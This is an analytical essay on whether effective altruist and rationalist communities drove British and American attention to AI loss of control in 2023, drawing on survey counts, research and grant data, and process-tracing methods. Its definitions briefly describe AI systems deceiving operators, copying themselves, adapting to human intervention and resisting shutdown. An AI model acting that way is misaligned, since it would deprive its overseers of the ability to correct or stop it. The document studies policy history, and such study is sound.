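# Effective altruist and rationalist AI safety communities and national attention to AI loss of control

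## The communities, the governments and the causal question

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It began largely in Oxford around 2010. The rationalist community studies how to reason well, and grew up around the website LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area. The two overlap heavily, and some members of each have long believed that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, with catastrophic results. Most of the communities' institutes and funders are in the United States and Britain. In November 2023 those two countries became the first to set up state bodies to test advanced AI for dangers, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. How far the communities' presence explains these actions is disputed.

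### Two movements and their institutes

The rationalist community is the older of the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. By 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, its staff had come to think that a machine far more capable than people might do enormous harm, even cause extinction, and they turned to preventing that instead. The institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning became the core texts of LessWrong, so readers who came for advice on clear thinking also found the argument about AI there. In Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had talked with MIRI's people on mailing lists for more than a decade, founded the Future of Humanity Institute and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*,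 which brought the argument to a much wider readership.

Effective altruists focused on charity before they turned to AI. In November 2009 Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a substantial part of their income to effective causes. Global poverty was still the most popular cause in the movement's first survey of itself, in 2014. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* attributes the later shift to a few philosophical works, including *Superintelligence* and a 2003 paper by Bostrom on how many lives the future could hold. The reasoning was that if future people matter as much as present ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then even a small reduction in the chance of extinction may do more good than almost any ordinary charity. AI looked like a large source of extinction risk that few people were working on.

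Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna finance Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which opened a programme on AI risk around 2016 and had granted about $330 million by 2023. Its grants kept MIRI and the Oxford institute going and paid for courses, fellowships and new organisations. Another patron, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, as *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund spent heavily in 2022, until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November.

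### Member, grantee, sympathiser, contact

People can be connected to these communities in several ways. Members call themselves effective altruists or rationalists, which is how the movement's own surveys count them. Grantees take money from one of the funders. Sympathisers share the worry about AI without belonging, and may have come to it through other sources. Contacts have only met members, worked with them or heard them speak.

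A grantee need not be a member of the communities. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but the grant did not turn OpenAI's staff into effective altruists. Campos and Schiff describe a lasting dispute over the grant within the communities. Some hold that it did harm by helping OpenAI to speed AI up, while others hold that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some say over safety. Geoffrey Hinton, whose authority comes from his work as a pioneer of deep learning, is a natural example of a sympathiser. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

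Press accounts often merge these relations. Byline Times (2023) reported that the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce contained "adherents" of effective altruism. It drew on an analysis of members' backgrounds by the campaign group The Citizens, whose report, *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), uses the same word. Someone's background can show a former employer or a grant, but neither amounts to adherence. Byline Times also described the movement as centred on "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. According to the EA Forum account, the movement's central organisations had been playing that practice down since about 2015.

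Scholars merge the categories too, with better reason. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues treat the overlapping groups as a single "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. That is sensible for studying a culture, but it causes a problem for a causal question. If everyone who fears losing control of AI counts as part of the community, then by definition the community is behind every government that expresses the fear. A usable definition has to be narrower, covering effective altruists and rationalists who work on AI risk and the institutes and funders tied to them. Relying on self-description would probably leave out some people, since the FTX collapse gave officials and researchers a good reason to avoid the label whatever they believed.

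### Loss of control, and what a safety institute does

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes it as the risk that human overseers can no longer constrain a system's behaviour. It lists three abilities as signs of this risk, which are deceiving operators, self-copying without help, and adapting to human attempts to intervene.

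Loss of control is distinct from existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A runaway AI system might do serious but recoverable damage, and an engineered plague could threaten the species even if every machine worked exactly as instructed. The idea of losing control also predates the effective altruist and rationalist communities. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. An official who writes that humanity might lose control of AI could therefore have got the idea from LessWrong, Wiener or films.

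An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies or tests advanced AI for dangers. Britain's began with three jobs: evaluating the most capable models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and academics. Loss of control was one of its four early priorities for testing. The others were misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons; harm to society, such as bias and manipulation; and the strength of the models' safeguards. The institute has no power to regulate, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

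The events to be explained fall within a few days:

- 26 October 2023: Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, warned in a speech at the Royal Society of humanity "losing control of AI completely", as Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, reported. Sunak also announced the British institute.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration issued there had 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union.
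- 1 November 2023: the US government announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- 2 November 2023: Britain launched its institute, converting the Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent body.

Both institutes have since changed their names, the American one twice. Delegates at the Bletchley summit discussed four kinds of risk, including "rogue AI", according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical philosophical paper, therefore overstates the summit's focus when it describes it as convened to address existential risks from AI. The UK government's press release for its institute, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, likewise covered a range of risks, from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme" ones, such as humanity losing control of AI.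 Why these governments acted on advanced AI so early is thus a separate question from why they included loss of control, and the two may have different answers.

### Four competing claims

The strongest claim is that neither government would have given loss of control early attention without the communities. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) makes a hostile version of this claim, "The weirdos have captured Westminster", and attributes the capture to money from Silicon Valley billionaires. An admirer of the communities could accept the same causal account and welcome the outcome.

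A more modest claim is that the communities sped up and shaped a response that was coming anyway. On this view, governments acted because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the institute's founding paper. The communities had spent two decades preparing arguments, people and proposals, which were available when ministers went looking for them. Campos and Schiff give roughly this account.

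Leaders may also have decided for their own reasons, with the communities then supplying staff and wording. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) gives some support to this view. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global AI summit in London as early as 2018, on ethics rather than catastrophe, and Sunak wanted economic growth and a role for Britain after it left the European Union. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman all work or have worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the communities' institutes, so they had no obvious motive to play down its influence. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) likewise calls the summit "something of a coup for Mr Sunak".

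Finally, the communities may have made little difference, because the heads of the leading AI laboratories can get a meeting with a head of government themselves. Britain has Google DeepMind, and the United States has most of the others. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. But the laboratories are not cleanly separate from the communities. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. That introduction, made around 2010, seems a weak reason to credit the communities with a briefing in 2023. Anthropic is harder to separate from them, because Dario Amodei was a leading figure in the effective altruist turn in AI safety before he founded the company.

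The claims lead to different expectations:

| Claim | Timing | Staffing | Wording | Countries without such communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Members' proposals come before each government's first step | Members or grantees advise before the decision | The communities' own terms appear in the first drafts | No early attention to loss of control, except by imitation |
| Sped up and shaped | ChatGPT moves many governments; those with communities nearby move sooner | Members are in place early enough to draft the options | Loss of control is more prominent than elsewhere | Similar action, later, with less about loss of control |
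| Supplied staff and wording | The leader's decision comes before the recruiting | Many members and grantees, hired afterwards | Growth and national standing first; loss of control enters with the new staff | Similar action at a similar time, with other staff and other language |
| Little difference | Action follows AI progress and warnings from laboratories | Few members in posts that matter, or easily replaced | Terms come from companies, scientists or older writing | Same timing and similar language, given a similar AI industry |

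Staffing at the end of 2023, the evidence the press has used most, is nearly useless for choosing among these possibilities, because a taskforce full of effective altruists fits every row but the last. The useful evidence is whether they arrived before or after the decision. Wording helps only where the vocabulary is distinctive. Finding "corrigibility", a term from MIRI's circle for an AI system's tendency to accept correction, in a ministerial paper would suggest the communities' influence, but "losing control" is too ordinary a phrase to do so. A country that reached the same worry early and independently would refute the claim that such communities are necessary everywhere, though they might still have been necessary in Britain.

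Early attention here means that by the end of 2023 a government had named loss of control in official documents or had funded a body to study it. One reason for this cutoff is that governments later copied the British and American institutes. From May 2024, governments from Canada to South Korea agreed to build a network of institutes on that model, and a country's decision to join is little evidence of what it would have done alone.

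### Why two cases make a hard test

Historians and political scientists often handle questions like this by process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by checking whether each step it requires left the expected traces. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the tests by what passing or failing them would establish. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. If no member of the communities had reached anyone in Downing Street before Sunak settled on a summit, the claim that the communities were necessary would be seriously weakened. Someone had, but such contact is unremarkable and adds little support. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing it does little to weaken the claim. A dated memo in which a member proposes the institute and a minister adopts the plan would nearly settle the matter, but failing to find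 one means little, since most such papers stay in the files. Straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as an official's attendance at a conference, makes a claim only slightly more or less plausible. A doubly decisive test, which is rare, confirms one claim and eliminates its rivals.

In a later addendum Collier points to work that treats these types as matters of degree, using Bayes' rule. For two claims A and B and a piece of evidence E:

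odds of A over B after seeing E = odds before × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a taskforce full of members is 90 per cent likely if the communities sped the response up and 80 per cent likely if they merely supplied staff afterwards. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so seeing such a taskforce moves someone from 50 per cent confidence that the communities sped the response up to about 53 per cent. Now suppose the memo has a 20 per cent chance of surfacing if they sped the response up and a 1 per cent chance if they merely supplied staff. Finding the memo raises the same person's confidence from 50 to about 95 per cent, while not finding it lowers their confidence only to about 45 per cent.

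The same addendum contains a warning against treating rival explanations as if only one could be true. Sunak might have wanted a summit for Britain's standing, and the communities might still be the reason loss of control was on the summit's agenda. The explanation may also differ between Washington and London.

Comparing the British and American governments cannot substitute for process tracing. Both countries have leading AI laboratories, elite universities and the English language, and each of these could have produced early attention without effective altruists. The same features also help explain why the communities grew where they did. The movement began among Oxford philosophers, rationalist culture spread through the same Silicon Valley circles that founded the AI companies, and the founding texts are in English. Because the supposed cause and its rivals are all present in both countries,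 the comparison cannot show which of them produced the attention. The cases are also not independent, since the British and American institutes agreed to work together from the day the British one opened.

Collier holds that comparisons of a few matched cases urgently need evidence from inside each case, which here means dated documents, appointments and participants' recollections. Countries with only some of the relevant features can also provide evidence. China, for example, has strong laboratories and elite universities but few effective altruists, and its officials do not work in English.

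## Counting members, researchers and money by country

Comparing countries requires a measure of the communities' size in each. Nobody keeps a register of effective altruists or rationalists, so the available measures come from voluntary surveys, lists of organisations and their staff, counts of research papers, and records of grants. The choice of measure matters a lot for Britain, which has about 4 per cent of the world's papers on AI safety but more than 20 per cent of the people on one list of AI safety organisations.

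### Where members live

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, surveys the movement every year or two. Its 2024 survey drew 2,078 respondents, about 40 per cent fewer than in 2022. Respondents select themselves, and nobody can check how well they represent the movement because its overall make-up is unknown. People loosely connected to the movement are probably less likely to respond than those at its core.

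Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5 per cent in the United Kingdom. Germany followed with 7.0 per cent, the Netherlands with 5.8, Canada with 4.8 and Australia with 3.9. Low- and middle-income countries together made up about 7 per cent, and roughly half of those respondents lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines.

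London had the most respondents of any city, with 6.7 per cent of the total, ahead of the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7), Washington (3.8) and New York (3.3). Half of British respondents live in London, while about one in nine American respondents live in Washington. This concentration may matter more than Britain's national total, because ministers, senior officials and Google DeepMind's head office are also in London. Washington's share has risen since the early surveys, and Elsey and Moss think this may reflect a shift towards policy work. They also warn that a city's share can jump because a local organiser urged people to respond.

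Of British respondents, 41 per cent were highly engaged in the movement, compared with 28 per cent in the rest of Europe and 24 per cent in the United States. Oxford, where 72 per cent of respondents put themselves in the top engagement category, accounts for part of Britain's lead, but Britain is ahead of the United States even without it. In Washington, 51 per cent chose the top category, well above the American average and slightly more than in London.

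British respondents also gave AI risk somewhat higher priority than Americans did. Elsey and Moss compared each person's average rating of four long-term causes (biosecurity, nuclear security, AI risk and existential risk) with their average rating of global poverty and mental health. The mean British score on this measure was about 0.18 higher than the American one, with a standard deviation of about 1 within each country. A randomly chosen British respondent would therefore lean further towards the long-term causes than a randomly chosen American only about 55 per cent of the time. A difference this small seems unlikely to change what a government does.

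Of the effective altruist respondents living in Britain, 34.1 per cent came from another country, compared with 12.4 per cent of those in the United States. Switzerland had the highest figure, 62 per cent, and the Netherlands and Canada each had about a third. People move for universities, jobs and the company of others who share their interests, and some may have moved to Britain after 2023 to work at the new British institute. The government's attention to AI could therefore partly explain the size of the British community in 2024.

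Volunteers run a smaller survey of LessWrong readers. In 2024, 49.3 per cent of those who gave a country lived in the United States, 6.9 per cent (19 people) in Britain, 6.6 per cent in Canada and 5.8 per cent in Germany. In the 2023 survey, which had twice as many respondents, Britain came fourth, behind Canada and Germany. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the rationalist community is much more American than effective altruism and is not especially strong in Britain. The two communities do overlap. In 2023, 28 per cent of respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 35 per cent answered "sorta".

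### Members per head

Raw shares favour large countries. Density is a better guide to how likely a student, journalist or official is to run into a member, and a rough figure takes one line of arithmetic:

respondents per million people = share of respondents × 2,078 / population in millions

Britain's 13.5 per cent of 2,078 is about 280 people, or 4.1 per million in a population of 69 million. The rates for the other countries below are calculated the same way, using rounded 2024 populations.

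| Country | Share of respondents | Approximate number | Population (millions) | Respondents per million | Relative to Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.9% | 39 | 1.4 | 28 | 6.9 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 120 | 18 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 280 | 69 | 4.1 | 1 |
| United States | 34.4% | 715 | 340 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 145 | 84 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The Estonian share comes from a reader's comment beneath the survey, not from Elsey and Moss's own text. If some respondents skipped the question about country, every density is a little too high, but the ratios stay the same.

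The Netherlands and Estonia both have a higher density of respondents than Britain, but neither was among the first countries to set up an AI safety institute. The United States was among the first, though its density is half Britain's. Density alone therefore cannot explain early attention. Total numbers fit better, because the United States and Britain have the two largest groups of respondents, but the two countries also share other likely causes of early attention.

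Rethink Priorities published per-head rankings for several earlier surveys but later left them out because small countries make them erratic. Many countries have gone from the top ten in one year to no respondents in the next. Iceland has about 400,000 people, so three Icelandic respondents would be enough to put it above the Netherlands. When a reader suggested excluding countries with only a handful of respondents, the survey team objected that this would discard real information about small countries that consistently do well or badly. The team found reasonably strong correlations between the rankings of different years, so the order is not pure noise.

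The Dutch and Estonian leads are probably not due to chance alone. A count of this kind typically varies by about its square root. Allowing for twice that variation in either direction gives ranges that do not overlap: 19 to 37 per million for Estonia, 5.5 to 7.9 for the Netherlands and 3.6 to 4.5 for Britain.

Uneven response rates are a more serious problem. Elsey and Moss point out, when discussing local group membership, that in a small country encouragement from a group's leaders can get nearly every member to take the survey. Only 25.8 per cent of British respondents belong to a local group, compared with 40 to 80 per cent in many countries, so a smaller share of them have an organiser urging them to respond. If British effective altruists were about 60 per cent as likely as Dutch ones to take part, the two countries' true densities would be equal. Response rates would have to differ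 sevenfold to explain Estonia's lead, which seems more than organisers' encouragement could produce.

Counting only highly engaged respondents also narrows the Dutch lead over Britain. Britain has about 1.7 per million people and the United States has 0.5. The Netherlands has about 1.9, if Dutch respondents are as engaged as the average for the rest of Europe. If a few committed people do most of the persuading of governments, Britain and the Netherlands are roughly level.

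The survey was done after the Bletchley summit, but a similar pattern existed before it. OscarD (2024), in *Number of EAs per capita by country*, used the 2022 survey and found that rates in northern and western Europe were comparable to those in English-speaking countries, with Estonia far ahead of the rest. Readers objected that the chart left out countries with few respondents, such as Portugal, and so made Europe look more uniformly keen on effective altruism than it is. One of them pooled the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found 4.03 effective altruists per million people in the English-speaking ones, about a third more than the 2.96 in the others.

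Attendance at the movement's 2024 London conference is a partial check on the survey. It can't be used to compare Britain with other countries, since 675 of the attendees lived in Britain, but the Netherlands and Germany are both a short journey away. The conference drew 61 people from the Netherlands and 95 from Germany, or 3.4 and 1.1 per million residents. The survey shows a somewhat larger gap in the same direction, so the high Dutch density is probably not just a result of who answered the survey.

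Another contributor to the same discussion plotted density against income per head and found that income predicted most of the variation. Britain, Israel, New Zealand and Estonia had more effective altruists than their income predicted, and the United States had fewer. Rich countries also have more AI researchers and more officials with time to think about distant risks, so wealth might explain a link between density and government attention.

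Most explanations offered for Estonia's numbers are local. Some contributors pointed to Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, but a former organiser in Estonia doubted that he had funded much community building there. Richard Annilo, who helped build the Estonian group, thought Estonia was a lucky case of a small country that found a few active organisers early and got its community members to answer the survey.

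### People and papers

Many effective altruists work on malaria or animal welfare, so a count of people who work on AI safety is a closer measure of the communities discussed here. McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work.

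McAleese found organisations with the help of Gemini, Google's AI model, and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said that it had 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought its count of 25 people was too high, since perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

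The list does not give countries, but the location of each organisation's head office provides a rough breakdown. Eleven organisations with head offices in Britain, including Google DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the testing company Apollo Research, account for about 250 of the 1,100 workers, or 23 per cent. Some of those people work abroad, and the count leaves out a few smaller British groups.

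A bigger difficulty is that 75 of the 250 work for the British government's AI Security Institute, the largest employer on the list, which Sunak announced in 2023 under a different name. Another 50 work for the European Union's AI Office and 10 for the American institute. It would be circular to count these people as part of the communities and then use the communities' size to explain why governments set up institutes. Without the 75, Britain's share falls to about 17 per cent. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, which study present harms more than catastrophes and have little to do with effective altruism.

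According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, 21 per cent of AI safety articles published between 2019 and 2024 had at least one author at an organisation in the United States, 12 per cent in China, 5 per cent in Germany and 4 per cent in Britain. Among the most cited articles, the shares were 30 per cent for the United States, 16 per cent for China and 6 per cent for Britain.

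| Country | EA Survey respondents, 2024 | LessWrong survey respondents, 2024 | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Most cited articles, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 49.3% | 21% | 30% |
| China | Under 3.5% | Too few to list | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 7.0% | 5.8% | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 6.9% | 4% | 6% |
| Canada | 4.8% | 6.6% | 3% | 4% |
| Australia | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2% | 4% |

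Britain does not stand out in papers per head. It produced about 36 articles per million people, compared with 44 in Australia, 36 in Canada, 35 in the United States and 31 in Germany. China produced the second most papers of any country but has a small presence in the surveys, which shows that a country can do a great deal of work labelled AI safety without many effective altruists.

Counts of AI safety research by country differ mainly because they define the field differently. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses "a very broad definition" that covers many ideas linked to safety and security. ETO trained a machine-learning model to identify articles that fit this definition, and the model sometimes makes mistakes. ETO searched only articles with English titles and abstracts, so the Chinese figure is probably too low. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, the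 German engineering firm best known for car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

ETO's figures are also a poor guide to trends. In its earlier data, for 2018 to 2023, the United States had 30 per cent of about 45,000 articles, or some 13,500. In its later data, for 2019 to 2024, the United States had 11,829, or 21 per cent. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count. ETO must have changed its data or method, so the apparent fall in the American share is not evidence of American decline.

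*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) looks more closely at what such papers contain. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for work that combined a term for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found more papers by following citations from eleven influential works. Of nearly 2,800 candidates they kept 383, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it describes the literature roughly as it stood when the two governments acted.

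The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong training labels that cause an image classifier to fail. The smallest, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call undesirable behaviour, contained the work on corrigibility and the few papers about existential risk. Loss of control received somewhat more attention than the size of that group suggests, because a mid-sized group covered systems whose goals diverge from what people want. Still, most academic research on AI safety was ordinary engineering by people who did not need effective altruism to motivate them.

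The review has the opposite bias to McAleese's list. It leaves out posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, where much of the communities' research first appears. It therefore counts a journal article on noisy labels but not a forum post on how to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown. The narrower count of people, despite its rough method, is more relevant to the question of who brought loss of control to governments' attention. The paper counts are a better guide to where a government could find technical expertise.

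### Where the grants go

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, in 2024 committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its giving to all causes in 2025 was just over $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

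The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists these sums alongside those of other donors. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
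| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

The bulletin's figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own $351 million, probably because the two cover different grants. The bulletin's compiler added up public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, while the funder counted particular kinds of work. On either figure, Coefficient Giving supplied around 70 per cent of the money the bulletin lists for 2025. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that AI safety philanthropy is concentrated in itself and its main backer, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

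Some of the newer money comes from outside the communities. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend on model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, pays mostly for academic science. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, distributes money from Tallinn, whose stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

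None of these totals is broken down by the recipient's country, so the only way to compare countries is to go through individual grants. Grants to British recipients include two from Open Philanthropy: about $1.6 million to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workplace for researchers (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025), and about $5.4 million over four years to the University of Oxford for research on the technical side of AI governance. In the United States, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute whose president, Jason Matheny, directed the money to its centre for technology and security policy.

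Smaller sums went elsewhere. Open Philanthropy paid about $250,000 towards office space for AI safety workers in Toronto and gave the University of Jena in Germany about $829,000 to build a test of whether language models can work out the structure of organic molecules. The Jena grant counts as German AI money but did little to create a German community worried about loss of control, so funding totals can mislead. These examples show that money crosses borders, but they are far too few to work out each country's share of the funding.

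Even a complete list of grants would not settle how much money to count for each country. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went in 2026 to Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. That grant could add as much as 16 percentage points to one country's share of the funder's expected total for the year. Another $68 million over three years went to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and has long had staff in several countries. A simple sum would also count some dollars twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026.

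The recent figures are also a poor guide to how much money the communities had when Britain and the United States set up their institutes. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than all its grants for work on AI risk up to 2023.

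## Does contact with the community change what experts and officials believe?

Effective altruist and rationalist communities could have caused early attention to AI loss of control only if meeting their members or reading their arguments made people more worried, or at least more willing to act on a worry they already had. A large community could live near a government for years without having this effect. Most of the evidence on the effect dates from after 2023, and only one of the studies below randomly assigned people to read different material.

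### When experts persuade governments

Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how something works, standards for judging claims about it, and a policy goal. A standard example is the nuclear scientists and strategists behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) uses five conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Cross that make such a group more likely to persuade. Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but applied the conditions to a much wider group that included AI researchers, engineers, students and campaigners. The conditions still need to be applied separately to the people who warned about loss of control in 2023.

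The first condition is that the issue is uncertain and politically prominent. In 2020 Belfield expected AI to become less novel and the terms of debate to become more fixed, but allowed that jumps in capability could keep raising new problems. ChatGPT was such a jump, and in May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

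Experts also need to have access to decision-makers and understand what they want. The communities had institutes in London and Oxford, and their funders were paying for advisers in Congress, but the heads of the AI companies had even better access.

The condition Cross calls policy field coherence is harder to satisfy. It requires respected quantitative data, a subject that involves technical systems, and goals that fit the habits of existing institutions. Belfield noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons had no casualty figures, because armies had not yet used the weapons. There were likewise no accident statistics for loss of control in 2023, so officials had to rely largely on thought experiments and experts' guesses. The research still has few outside checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that cited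 an independent replication or audit of its central claim. That was a pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 per cent. The communities' proposals did fit institutional habits, since regulators already expect aircraft and medicines to be tested before anyone uses them.

The fourth condition, that experts get involved early or work on a technical stage of policy, clearly held. Neither Britain nor the United States had a general law on advanced AI, and deciding how to test a model requires specialist knowledge.

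Finally, the group should be credible, and more united and certain than its competitors. The communities were united. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many researchers share offices, friends and funders in a handful of cities. Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The communities' credibility was weaker. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe". Another researcher compared academics' suspicion of it to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Hinton and Bengio made the argument more credible than the communities could have made it on their own.

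Two of these conditions, the prominence of the issue and the early stage of policy, favoured every group with views on AI in 2023, including companies and researchers who study bias. Any special influence the communities had must therefore have come from their access, their unity, or how well their proposals suited officials. The theory also only identifies when persuasion is likely. A minister already alarmed by ChatGPT would have sought out experts under the same conditions.

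### Observing the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre, studied how the communities spread their ideas. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described noticing a tight cluster of people with these interests at AI events while a graduate student at Berkeley. When Sam Bankman-Fried's money began to reach them in 2022, Ahmed wanted to see what such a close-knit, well-placed group would do with it. A CITP seminar notice lists the four channels the team examined.

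Career advice and online forums bring people in and keep them. Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career to match. After taking a job at a company that builds language models, the student still reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. Forecasters attach dates and probabilities to events that nobody has observed, and a journalist or official can repeat these numbers without knowing the argument behind them. Researchers often publish papers without peer review, which lets others build on them quickly. Prize competitions pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions the community has chosen.

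The study helps explain how a small group could place people in companies, universities and policy organisations. It also shows that contact with the community does not always lead people to adopt its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Others wore effective altruist merchandise and said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

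Ahmed went further in the interview and called the influence on media and policy "extraordinarily effective". Observing the community cannot establish that. It would take evidence about the officials, such as what they believed before and after they met its members, or what similar officials who never met them believed. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study rival communities in depth, so they could not compare this one's effect with that of, say, researchers on algorithmic discrimination. ChatGPT came out during the work, which makes the community's influence harder to isolate. Ahmed has said that sceptical people on the fringes of the community suddenly became very concerned when they saw what ChatGPT could do. They had already been in contact with the community for some time when the technology changed.

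### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how much AI experts knew about safety concepts and compared this with their views on risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the few safety researchers who responded came from a Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey.

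Respondents rated their knowledge of four safety concepts on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well":

| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
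| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

The last two terms come from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so knowing them is a fair sign of contact with the communities' writing. Field states in the abstract that only 21 per cent of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the survey's figures 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and more had at least heard of it.

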